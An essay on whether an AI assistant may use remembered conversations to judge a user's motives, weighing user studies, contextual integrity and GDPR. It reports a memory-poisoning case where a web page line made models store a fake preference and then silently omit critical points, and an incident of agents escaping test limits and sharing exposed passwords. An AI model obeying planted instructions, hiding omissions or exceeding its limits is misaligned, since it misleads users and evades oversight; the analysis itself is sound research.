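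Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that the kind of oppression philosophers usually imagine prevents reflection altogether. If that is right, most people in Dana's position could still give a meaningful answer, so this worry may not justify consulting the record instead of asking them. Dana may not be able to answer honestly if her partner is reading over her shoulder, but an assistant that displays her March remark on the screen could make things worse.

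Asking whose idea a decision was can be unsettling even when the answer is reassuring. Christman describes a woman who tells her longtime partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to the relationship. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, her partner will be shaken. Questioning one's own decision can have a similar effect. Dana may have been at peace with hers until software asked her whose idea it was.

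Memory helps most when the user doesn't know part of the history, as with the revolutionary. That will be unusual, because most of what an assistant knows about Dana's life came from Dana. But the assistant can sometimes notice a pattern in things she told it separately.

### How software infers motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system at Stanford University to find such patterns. They wanted personal assistants to act on why people do things, because help based only on what people do can reinforce habits they would rather lose. For example, a student who has ChatGPT finish her homework may want to learn the subject.

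The method first uses a language model to turn raw records into observations, short factual descriptions of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the chat history of a user called Amy. She asked ChatGPT to make a paper more theoretically grounded, found the result too pretentious, and told it to stick to refining.

A reasoning model then groups observations that recur, contradict each other or are in tension, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. It inferred that Amy wants to write faster with AI but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. The system links each insight to the observations that support it.

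The model then repeats the process over a longer period, using the insights as input. This helps to separate motives that recur in many settings from those that appear in only one. The final insight about Amy was that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible, and it came with a note that it applied to presenting academic work. Zhao and colleagues used three layers in their tests: observations, insights within each day and insights across days. They warn that too many layers could make the conclusions too abstract.

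One observation can support several insights, which is why the structure is called a lattice. Suppose a user spends the day juggling administrative tasks. This suggests someone who overcommits if the user also has a record of volunteering for extra work, or someone avoiding harder work if the user has a list of unfinished priorities. Dana's remark can also be read in more than one way. If her other chats include requests for quick dinners and a search for jobs near home, a model could reasonably conclude either that she is arranging her life around her partner's anger or that she is tired of long hours and wants her evenings back.

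To test the insights, the researchers recorded the computer screens of nine people for at least four days each. The participants then gave 174 ratings on a scale from -3 to 3, half for insights and half for statements from an earlier system that mainly describes what users do. For depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who they were, the insights averaged 1.17 and the earlier system's statements averaged -0.37. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the earlier system's statements averaged 1.72.

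Zhao and colleagues say that the extra depth came without a loss of accuracy, because the accuracy gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That seems a little generous, since a study with only nine participants could easily have missed a real loss, and the best estimate is that the insights were somewhat less accurate. The ratings also measure whether people recognised themselves in a statement, not whether the stated motive caused what they did.

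The second trial tested whether insights improve the help people get. Twelve other participants rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their own tasks. Half the proposals drew on insights about the person, and the rest only on facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the proposals based on insights averaged 4.60 for addressing participants' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others. Both kinds averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For one student writing a report, the agent without insights offered an outline with sources. The agent with insights had inferred that she jumped between websites when work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks.

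So software can infer motives well enough to be of some help. But most of these motives were habits, such as comparing oneself with peers or putting off difficult work. Neither trial tested whether the system could identify what had caused a particular wish, or whether another person had prompted it, which is what the assistant would need to know about Dana. The participants had also agreed to be recorded, and their screens gave the system much more information than a few saved notes would.

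The system also made errors. One participant said that several insights were skewed because they were based only on her spring break. Another found an insight "dramatized", and the researchers acknowledge that the system tends to overinterpret. In a third case, the system identified a conflict between a participant's research and his evenings cooking with friends, and treated it as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that this was bad for him, and he began to wonder whether his life was in disarray.

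With Dana, an assistant would be most likely to make that last mistake. Her late hours probably do conflict with her life at home. If she puts home first, an outsider could say that she is giving in to her partner or that she has sensible priorities, and choosing between those descriptions is partly a moral judgement. Zhao and colleagues name contextual integrity as one possible guide to when a system should not draw an insight at all.

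### What one remark can show

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a single remark should move the assistant. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a resignation letter without giving a reason, and a partner's pressure lies behind 100 of the requests, or 10%. Suppose also that a remark like Dana's appears in the records of 60% of the users under pressure and 20% of the others. That gives 60 users with the remark who are under pressure and 180 who are not. The chance that a user with the remark is under pressure is therefore 60 out of 240:

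(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

The remark is useful evidence, since it raises the chance from 10% to 25%. But if the assistant treated every user who made it as being under pressure, it would be wrong about three in four of them. People tend to overestimate a clue like this because they focus on how well it fits the suspicion (60% of pressured users made the remark) and forget how many users have partners who simply dislike late nights.

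A second remark of the same strength would raise the chance to 50% if it were independent of the first, but often it wouldn't be. If Dana mentioned one quarrel in two conversations, or if the software saved a note about the quarrel and later copied it into a summary, the assistant would have the same evidence twice.

The answer to a question can shift the estimate further than the remark did. Suppose Dana replies that she has accepted a better job. If 50% of users who are not under pressure would say something like this, compared with 10% of those who are, the chance that she is under pressure falls from 25% to about 6%. The 10% allows for users under pressure who give a false answer.

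With the original numbers, a user whose record contains nothing about a partner still has about a 5% chance of being under pressure, because 40% of pressured users never mentioned it. An assistant that asked careful questions only when its memory contained a warning sign would miss that 40% of the people it was trying to help.

### Incomplete, outdated and second-hand records

Nobody knows these percentages, and an assistant's records are a poor source for estimating them because people go to an assistant when they have something to fix. Dana mentioned her partner while writing an apology, and she had no reason to open a chat on the evenings when they got on well. If this habit is common, remarks about angry partners will be frequent even in the records of people under no pressure. If 40% of those records contain such a remark, rather than 20%, the chance that Dana is under pressure falls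 from 25% to 14%.

Facts also go out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test that simulates ten professional users over long periods and strains memory systems by repeatedly revising and deleting the users' activities. *HabitusMem* distinguishes between a claim that a later one supersedes and a claim that the user retracts by asking the assistant to stop using it. If Dana says in May that her partner no longer minds her hours, the March note is out of date. If she says to leave her partner out of it, the note may still be true, but she has withdrawn it from use.

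Old facts are harder to handle when an assistant judges where a request comes from, because a fact that is no longer true may still explain why the user wants something. Suppose Dana's partner pressed her to leave in March and dropped the subject in April, by which time she had made up her mind. A memory system that keeps only the current position would have replaced the evidence of that pressure with a note that there is no conflict at home. If the system never updated its notes, it would present the March quarrel as current. The assistant would need to know what was true at each time and when Dana first thought of leaving.

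Dana's remark about her partner is also weaker evidence than a remark about herself would be, because it is one person's account of another, made while she was apologizing. "Angry" could mean shouting or just a short silence. Her partner never sees the remark and so can't clarify it. If the assistant concludes that Dana is under pressure, it also concludes that her partner is applying it.

Some memory entries don't come from the user. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested assistants on 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health and money, changing only what the assistant's memory held. In one version, the user had asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro responded every time by saving that the user preferred very short answers and didn't want warnings. In later answers, Gemini left out a critical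 point 93% of the time and DeepSeek 84%, almost always without saying so.

The results from these two models don't show how often the strongest assistants would make this mistake. But they do show that an assistant searching its memory for a user's long-standing preferences may find one that a stranger wrote. The assistant has to know where a remembered note came from before it can use the note to judge where a request comes from.

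### When the wish began with the assistant

The assistant may have helped cause the request. Suppose that in April Dana asked it how to cope with long hours, and it suggested, among other things, that she consider leaving her job, which she hadn't thought of before. In May she asked about notice periods, and the software saved a note that she was thinking of resigning. If the assistant consulted its memory in June, resigning would look like a settled wish that she had held for several weeks, and nothing in the note would show that the assistant's own suggestion had prompted it.

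Assistants can make choices for users as well as suggestions. After saving the planted preference for short answers without warnings, Cahyono's two models picked an option for the user in 80% and 95% of the decisions that depended on the user's own values. With a neutral memory, they never did. If a user accepts such a choice and returns a month later for help carrying it out, the request will look like the user's own idea.

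On most accounts, a wish that began with good advice still belongs to the person who took it. Frankfurt would have no objection if Dana endorses the decision. Advice also doesn't normally bypass her judgement in Mele's sense, since she has to weigh it. Advice that leaves something out is a harder case. Christman counts access to minimally accurate information among the conditions of competent choice. Cahyono found that when users had said they liked brief answers, between 78% and 96% of the models' omissions were silent. If the April answer recommended leaving without mentioning that Dana would lose a bonus due in July, she chose without a fact she needed and had no way of knowing it was missing.

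The assistant may know something about the history of Dana's wish to resign that she does not. She remembers what her partner said, but she may well have forgotten where she first read that she should think about resigning, and the answer she read did not warn her about the bonus. An assistant that can search the old chat could tell her that it suggested leaving in April and should have mentioned the bonus. It could do this without using the remark about her partner, and Dana could then decide whether she still wants the letter.

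## What users expect and what they have agreed to

Dana might be glad to learn that the assistant's April answer left out her bonus but resent a question about her partner, even though both would come from an old chat. Her reaction depends on the terms on which she thought she was speaking. She never stated those terms, so this section looks at what people in her position usually expect and then at what they have agreed to.

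### Interviews with disabled users

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from disabled people with long practice at deciding whom to tell about something personal. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The participants included blind people, wheelchair users, people who are hard of hearing and people with chronic illnesses. The lead researcher, who uses a wheelchair, ran every interview, and the team analysed the answers using contextual integrity.

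When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six participants began by describing an instruction they had given it. One blind participant mentions a screen reader and asks the assistant to leave out stray asterisks. A wheelchair user asks ChatGPT for accessible outings but has never named the underlying condition to it or to an employer of more than five years. A third participant tells ChatGPT about an anxiety disorder before asking for feedback on writing, but would not mention it when asking for help formatting a bibliography.

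Participants named a diagnosis when the task was medical, such as interpreting lab results, or when they hoped it would save them further explanation. The diagnosis alone was not always enough. One participant told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and expected it to take into account that they could not stand, but it later warned them not to stand up too quickly.

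Dana's March remark fits this pattern, since she gave a detail needed for the apology and was not trying to describe her relationship. One participant said that an assistant, unlike a person, never asks, so users have to volunteer whatever the task requires. Nobody proposed that assistants start asking about disability. One person would have answered such a question and another disliked the idea, so even asking Dana an open question has some drawback.

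Some participants thought of a chat as going to the assistant that answers, and others as going to the company that keeps the record. Six had the assistant in mind, which needs the facts to help and doesn't judge, and they talked more freely to assistants than to people. One of them would rather tell an assistant than a Lyft driver about being blind, because drivers had cancelled on hearing it. Three others thought first of the company and told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted. A companion-app user in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) also thought of the company and was sure it kept a copy.

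Taheri and colleagues conclude that their participants applied the norms they use with people, but had different recipients in mind. If Dana thought she was confiding in a discreet assistant, a tactful question in June might not trouble her. If she thought she was telling the company, she might ask why it had kept the remark at all. People can also switch between these views. One participant had written their disability into an assistant's standing instructions to save effort. When the company behind one of their assistants later quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether somebody there had read about everything they struggle with.

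One participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, objected to being evaluated by the assistant itself. They use ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build up enough information to produce "an evaluation of who I am". In an early chat, they had asked which jobs would suit their access needs, and ChatGPT had told them, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. Their worry is separate from concerns about data leaks or the company's use of the data. An assistant that works out why Dana wants to resign is doing roughly what this participant tries to prevent by not using an account. This is one person's view, but it is the only one in the interviews that bears directly on being judged.

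### When a remark becomes a standing fact

Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining themselves repeatedly. One blind participant complained that their smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind". Repeating an access need in every chat is a burden for people who type slowly, so a rule that simply weakened memory would hurt some of the users it was meant to protect.

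But memory also led assistants to apply remarks participants had made for one task to every task. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it now adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it. When the same person asked about dinner with a friend, the assistant said the restaurant didn't suit a diet the participant had discussed elsewhere. An assistant recorded another participant, who does research for clients, as working for organisations they had only looked up.

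Health details seem especially prone to this. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed about 179,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health information in about 21% of them. The saved memories tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. ChatGPT may therefore treat a user who once asked about a bad week as someone with a lasting condition.

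Two participants in the disability interviews judged the reuse of an old remark by its relevance to the present request. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain which earlier remark it was using and why it was bringing it up now. Some details were unacceptable to some participants regardless of relevance. The one who wanted an explanation would not want an assistant to remember questions about "feminine health", and another wanted nothing medical saved. A third couldn't imagine minding any of it.

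In Dana's case, disclosure is a better test than relevance, because her March remark is relevant only if judging her reasons is part of the task. An assistant would pass the disclosure test if it told her it was asking because of something she mentioned in March, but not if it softened the letter without comment.

Taheri and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from their findings. Twelve interviews can show how people reason but not how common each view is. The participants knew a lot about technology, nine of them were White, and most had been disabled since birth or early childhood. Two of the three who thought first of the company were also among the lightest users, so the split may partly reflect how much experience people had. The interviewer sometimes offered her own examples when a question got little response. The most serious limit for studying how assistants judge motives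 is that participants could describe only what they had noticed, so they could not object to conclusions an assistant had drawn without telling them.

### Larger studies of sharing and recall

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Each read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation or researcher received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose, the topics and whether anyone had asked the user first.

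The average appropriateness rating was 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymising the chats lowered it by a little over 1. Ratings did not detectably differ between hospitals and insurance companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes.

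This is a problem for contextual integrity, because on Nissenbaum's account the recipient should matter a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to such sharing whoever receives the data, or that the scenarios left out the distinctions they care about. The first explanation has some support, because even with consent, anonymity and identifying details removed, the estimated rating for the study's reference scenario was 41, below the midpoint. People still disliked the sharing, though slightly less than without the safeguards. Telling users that someone had collected their data scored almost as well as asking them first, which suggests that secrecy was a large part of what bothered them.

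The scenarios were all about passing chats on to others, not about an assistant using an old chat itself. A closer question in the same survey asked whether respondents would let chatbots use their chat history in exchange for more personalised answers. They averaged 63 out of 100, compared with 35 for search history and 17 for email. So users who dislike outsiders seeing their chats may still be fairly happy for the assistant to use them.

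People may speak differently if they expect an assistant to remember. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) describes a study in which 127 Americans talked to a chatbot on two days. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the other half as a companion that would. One session covered hobbies and the other covered loneliness and relationships, in random order.

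When the emotional session came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger, the chatbot that promised to forget, rating their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 compared with 5.2 for the companion. When the session about hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people were keener to go on talking to the companion. So the promise to forget mattered most to people who had to discuss something painful with a chatbot they had just met. One participant in the companion group admitted to keeping answers about relationships vague. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how honest they said they were or how much they wrote, so this is stronger evidence about comfort than about people holding back. The chatbots also differed in more than memory, since one posed as a stranger and the other as a friend.

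Messages in the experiment had two recipients, the chatbot and the researchers. The chatbot promised some participants that it would forget, but the researchers logged everyone's messages for technical reasons without reading them. Similarly, a company may hold messages from a temporary chat that its commercial assistant cannot recall.

The largest of these studies, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), found little objection to memory. It had 992 people talk to an AI adviser about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's adviser received summaries of their earlier sessions, while another group's had no memory of them. The two groups did not differ in how much they regretted sharing information, how appropriate they found the replies or how creepy they found the chatbot. An exploratory count suggested that people whose adviser had memory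 disclosed more as the days went on, although they did not report doing so.

That counts against any claim that people resent simply being remembered. But every session was about relationships, so a remark from Monday that came up again on Tuesday was still in its original context. Dana's remark, by contrast, has moved from a conversation about an apology to one about her job. After five days, people in all the groups were also more willing to say that sharing intimate information with AI is acceptable. This gives some support to Apthorpe's warning about companies shaping what users expect.

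People are divided about whether memory improves the answers they get. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with their personal memories and one without. When the model was instructed to use memories where appropriate, they preferred the answer with memory 39% of the time and the answer without it 42% of the time. When it was instructed to bring in personal context whenever possible, they preferred the answer without memory 49% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the figures don't describe everyday chats, where memory may often change very little.

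None of these studies asked people whether an assistant may use what they once said to judge why they want something now. Cox and colleagues tested a promise to remember, and the comparison of answers tested whether people liked the result. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their models to use only what participants had stated, without speculating, and they identify the effect of inferred attributes as a gap for later research. Tran and colleagues came nearest, because two of their purposes were "assessing mental health" and "predicting human behavior". Respondents rated these about the same as improving the user's experience, though in every case somebody other than the assistant did the assessing. The evidence therefore supports fairly broad acceptance of recall, especially when it is on topic, but does not show whether Dana would accept being assessed.

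### Whether leaving memory on counts as agreement

A company could answer that Dana has already accepted it, because the settings explain memory and she left it switched on. This answer is based on the theory that privacy is control. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them.

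The strongest form of the argument rests on how much people differ, and doesn't require anyone to have read the terms of service. One of the disabled participants wanted an assistant to remember everything, provided nobody else could open the account, and another didn't want to be remembered at all. Westin's surveys divided Americans into people who guard their privacy closely, people who hardly care and a large middle group who weigh each case. Any single norm would be wrong for many of them. Only Dana knows how much a remark about her partner matters to her and how much she values an assistant that knows her circumstances. A philosopher or regulator who decides for her treats her stated wishes as not fully her own, which is what worried us about the assistant.

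Dana's consent is also easier to withdraw than most, because she can switch memory off, delete a note or open a temporary chat whenever she likes. She has had months of useful answers from the feature, so she has some idea of what she is accepting.

Under contextual integrity, consent is one transmission principle among many. Agreeing to let someone have information doesn't mean agreeing to everything they might do with it. If Dana gives a neighbour her spare key, she would still be angry to find them looking through her desk, because the key came with terms that neither of them stated.

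A careful follower of Westin should accept much of this. His definition of privacy covers how and to what extent others learn about us, so Dana would need control over how an assistant uses what it remembers as well as whether it remembers. Someone who takes control seriously has as much reason as Nissenbaum to doubt that one memory switch, covering everything from lunch preferences to the state of a relationship, shows what Dana decided about a question in June.

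The two theories differ on how much it settles if Dana agrees to the specific use. Suppose the settings included an option to let the assistant check whether big decisions were really hers, and she turned it on. On the control theory, her agreement would settle the matter for her own information. On Nissenbaum's account, it would count heavily, but somebody could still ask whether such checks suit a tool for writing letters and whether they are fair to her partner.

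The present argument relies on Dana having left a general switch alone, so it does not require such an option to exist. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven products with memory, of which only Mistral's has it off by default. A person who keeps a default may have chosen it, or may not know there was a choice. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory in software work, found that 15 of its 20 participants knew information could carry over between chats, and only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. One of the disabled participants learned during the interview that assistants remember anything.

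Wider surveys suggest similar confusion about what happens to chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, taken in June 2026, 53% of people did not know or weren't sure that companies use conversations to train AI. This figure needs some caution because DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy and benefits from such a result. Training is also a different use from memory, but people who don't know about training have probably not thought hard about memory.

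Agreement is harder still when users can't see what the system has kept. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of its saved entries for European and American users without being asked, and Zaman and Hoque found the same for more than 95% of entries in their four countries. Jarin and colleagues opened accounts for invented users, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika personal facts about them, and then questioned each product about what it had stored. On average, the memory that users could view held about 20% less than the researchers could draw out. All five products still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything. They ran the tests in June and July 2026, before Anthropic rebuilt Claude's memory around a list that is meant to show everything, so Claude may do better now. But users who looked through their memories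 that summer, found nothing worrying and left the feature on had agreed based on an incomplete list.

Better settings would not solve the last problem, which is that nobody can specify in advance when a remark will be relevant. Taheri and colleagues asked eight participants about a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it, and four rejected the idea. One, who had worked in software for fifteen years, said the trouble was knowing *when* a fact should apply: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." Dana could have ticked a box in March to keep her remark, but she had no way of knowing it would bear on a resignation three months later.

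Dana couldn't have pictured the June use, which weakens the claim that she agreed to it. For the same reason, a rule requiring her to approve each use in advance would block nearly everything memory is good for, including the reuse that seven of the twelve participants wanted. The assistant could instead ask at the moment of reuse, which fits the wish to have the source announced. But an assistant that asks Dana whether it may take her March remark into account has already used the remark in deciding to ask.

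### Purpose limitation in European law

European law doesn't leave everything to agreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, includes a principle called purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b). A company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may then use it for new purposes only if they are compatible with the original ones.

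If Dana lives in the EU, the first step is to identify the purpose for which the company used her conversation in March. If it was to help with an apology, judging her reasons in June is a new purpose. If it was to remember what users say and give them better answers later, the company can argue that the purpose in June is the same, so it doesn't have to show that the two are compatible. This gives companies a reason to describe the purpose broadly. In 2013, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data-protection authorities warned that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as a specific purpose. A sentence about personalisation could be criticised for the same reason, though a company that explained memory in detail would have a better case.

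Most older services gave users a better idea of how their information would be used. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) treats the purpose implied by a form as part of its transmission principle, so people filling in a job application know roughly what the employer will do with their answers. A general assistant implies no such purpose. Users set one through what they ask, but the company's privacy policy allows a much broader one.

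If June does count as a new purpose, Article 6(4) lists what the company has to consider, unless Dana consents to the new use or a law provides for it. The factors come close to a contextual integrity analysis:

| Factor in Article 6(4) | For the June use | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both times, Dana wanted help with a piece of writing | Neither request included judging her reasons |
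| Context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company | She uses a product that openly offers memory | She mentioned a private detail to get one task done |
| Nature of the data | An everyday remark, outside the specially protected categories | It describes conflict at home and involves another person |
| Possible consequences | A question might help her if she is under pressure | A false suspicion, or a letter weaker than the one she wanted |
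| Safeguards | She can view and delete memories | She may not find every note, or know that one affected the letter |

The law doesn't specify how to weigh these factors, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about the result. Asking Dana an open question seems defensible, since the consequences are mild and she can correct a mistake at once. Using remembered conversations to judge her motives without telling her is harder to defend. Under Article 13(3), a company that intends to use data for a further purpose has to tell the person beforehand. A general notice about memory might satisfy that duty, but it would have to cover judging users' motives, and a line about more helpful answers hardly does.

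The legal standard for consent is also stricter than the one used in the argument from the memory switch. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and given through a clear affirmative act. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Leaving a default switched on is inactivity. But a company doesn't always need consent. It can argue that memory is necessary for its contract with the user, or that it has a legitimate interest that the user's own interests do not override. So Dana may not have legally consented to memory, and the company may still be acting lawfully.

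Her position would be different in the United States, which has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy regulations come fairly close. They include a test of whether a use fits the consumer's reasonable expectations, given the relationship with the business, the type of information and what the business disclosed.

### Profiling, health data and Dana's partner

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, particularly to analyse or predict things such as their work performance, health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that searches Dana's old chats to decide whether resigning is her own idea probably fits that definition. Looking up her job title for the letterhead probably doesn't, because it involves no evaluation. The definition therefore separates recall from judgement,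 a distinction that the user studies mostly did not test.

Profiling is not forbidden. If the company relies on its legitimate interests, Dana can object under Article 21, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Article 22 sets stricter rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. A question about her partner would not qualify, and a refusal to write the letter probably wouldn't either, since she could write it herself.

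Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data stronger protection by prohibiting its processing unless an exception applies. For an assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which will rarely be true of someone typing a request.

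Participants in the disability interviews distinguished a need from a diagnosis, and many shared only the need. The GDPR defines health data more broadly, as any data about physical or mental health that reveals something about a person's health status, so a standing note that a user needs step-free restaurants probably counts even if the user never named a condition. Explicit consent would let users who want such notes keep them, and Claude's opt-in for sensitive topics works in a similar way.

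Dana's March remark was not about her health, but a judgement based on it might be. If the assistant combined the remark with some late-night chats and noted that she wanted to resign because she was depressed, that note would very likely be health data, even though nothing she typed was. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that the special protection extends to data that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic, as when the name of someone's partner reveals their sexual orientation. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a guess that exists only while a model is composing an answer.

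Dana's partner hasn't agreed to anything, and also has rights under the GDPR if the notes make the partner identifiable. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, so Dana did nothing unlawful by mentioning the quarrel, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant. Under Article 14, a company that obtains someone's data from another person normally has to inform the person the data is about. The company doesn't have to do this if the effort would be disproportionate, and it will usually have no way to reach the partner. If Dana is under pressure at home, telling her partner what she said could put her in danger.

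## Whether later use by the same assistant is a new flow

Asking about consent or compatible purposes presupposes that the June use needs some kind of permission. A company could argue that it doesn't, because Dana told the assistant about her partner and the same assistant later took account of what she had said. That argument would fail under the GDPR, which regulates the use of data as well as its transfer. But contextual integrity is a theory about flows, and it is less obvious that the later use was a flow.

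### The case that nothing has flowed

The argument has three steps:

1. Contextual integrity governs flows of information between parties.
2. Dana told the assistant about her partner in March, and the same assistant uses the remark in June.
3. So nothing has flowed in June, and no informational norm applies.

The first step follows from Nissenbaum's definition of a flow, and the second matches how most people would describe what happened. A family doctor who sees a patient about insomnia may remember that the patient's mother died in the spring. Nobody would call that a breach of privacy, and an old friend who forgot the death would seem cold. We don't ask permission to remember what people tell us, and if every recollection were a flow, we would need a norm to govern each one.

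Some researchers who test assistants make a similar distinction. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes CIMemories, a test that uses contextual integrity to judge which facts about a user are appropriate for which recipients. Leading models broke the norms for up to 69% of the facts. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between only the user and the assistant, and they distinguish the faults they found from violations of contextual integrity.

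One of those faults is "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one area of life influences an answer about another, even though it is irrelevant to the request. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on 200 test cases. The researchers had searched for cases that would make models fail, so this is not the rate in everyday use. If an assistant softened a resignation letter because it remembered Dana's home life, that would probably count as a leak, but Pulipaka and colleagues would treat it as a distorted answer, whether or not it also breached privacy.

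The argument covers only uses that stay between Dana and the assistant. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) imagine a cancer survivor whose country's law lets them keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The first step of the argument can't defend this use, because information has reached a new party.

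### Whether the recipient is the same

Suppose a doctor also sits on the panel that hires teachers for a village school, and one applicant is a patient she once treated for depression. If she votes against him because of his depression, she has not told anyone about it, yet most people would say she had betrayed a confidence. Nissenbaum's theory can explain why, because it identifies recipients by the role in which they act. The applicant told her about his depression in her role as his doctor, not as a panel member. One person can therefore be two recipients, so the second step of the argument would be false in this case.

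The assistant's role may also have changed. In March it was helping Dana with her writing. If in June it considers whether her decision is really her own, it is acting more like a lawyer who checks that a client is signing away a house freely, which Dana didn't ask it to do. If this is a separate role, her remark has passed from a writing helper to someone assessing her decision.

This reply can create too many recipients, because anyone who does something new could count as a new one. A friend who helps with an apology in March and with moving house in June would be two recipients, and would need a fresh justification for remembering that Dana has a bad back. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu limit this by requiring that parameter values not be arbitrary and that they reflect roles that belong to the context. A reasonable test is whether people recognise two roles with separate duties, so that someone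 could hold one without the other.

The doctor and the panel member pass that test, while a helper with apologies and a helper with resignation letters do not. A judge of Dana's independence is harder to classify, because good helpers sometimes ask people whether they are sure. The assistant most plausibly changes roles when its conclusion affects what it will do for her, for example if it delays the letter or writes a weaker one. If it asks a question and then writes the letter she wants, it is still a helper.

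We can't identify the parties to a flow by tracking how text moves inside a product. The memory system has to send the model the March remark again because the model retains nothing between chats. If this transfer between components counted as a new flow, Dana's tenth message in a single chat would cause a new flow of the first nine, since the software sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one.

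Boundaries that users can see are better evidence of a separate recipient. If a company offers a persona with its own name and job, such as a fitness coach, users reasonably think they are talking to a coach, and a separate persona that helps with tax returns could reasonably count as a separate recipient. A project with its own memory differs slightly. The assistant may be the same one the user talks to elsewhere, but the company has told the user that what they say in the project will stay there, so using it outside the project would break a stated term whether or not the recipient had changed.

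Agents that belong to one company can also be separate from each other when they work on separate tasks. KC and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of an internal security test. Some left notes in an outside memory service, and agents working on other tasks found them, along with exposed passwords. Nobody had designed or authorised that sharing, and it would be odd to defend it as OpenAI's agents merely remembering something.

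Another weakness of defending the June use by comparison with an old friend is that the defense has to combine the company's permanence with the assistant's apparent intimacy. The interviews with disabled users showed that some people think of the assistant as the recipient and others think of the company. The company is the same in March and June, but it isn't a friend. The assistant may seem like one, but it is the same from one chat to the next only because the company's software makes it so.

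The theory's supporters have noticed that the company's position is unclear. *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall, 2018) reprints a survey he wrote with Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum of 20 computer-science papers. They found that the papers' designs often left out the people who run a system, and suggested recognising an "operator" role with its own privileges and responsibilities. One could then ask what an operator may do with Dana's remark between her conversations, without deciding how many assistants she has talked to.

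### The terms on which Dana spoke

Even if the recipient is the same, the third step doesn't follow from the other two. A norm covers the terms on which information passes, and those terms can bind the recipient long afterwards. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) discusses national statistics offices, which let researchers study records of individual households only to understand the population, and treats this restriction as part of the transmission principle. A researcher who uses the records to look up a neighbour's income has received nothing new, but has broken the terms on which the office released the data.

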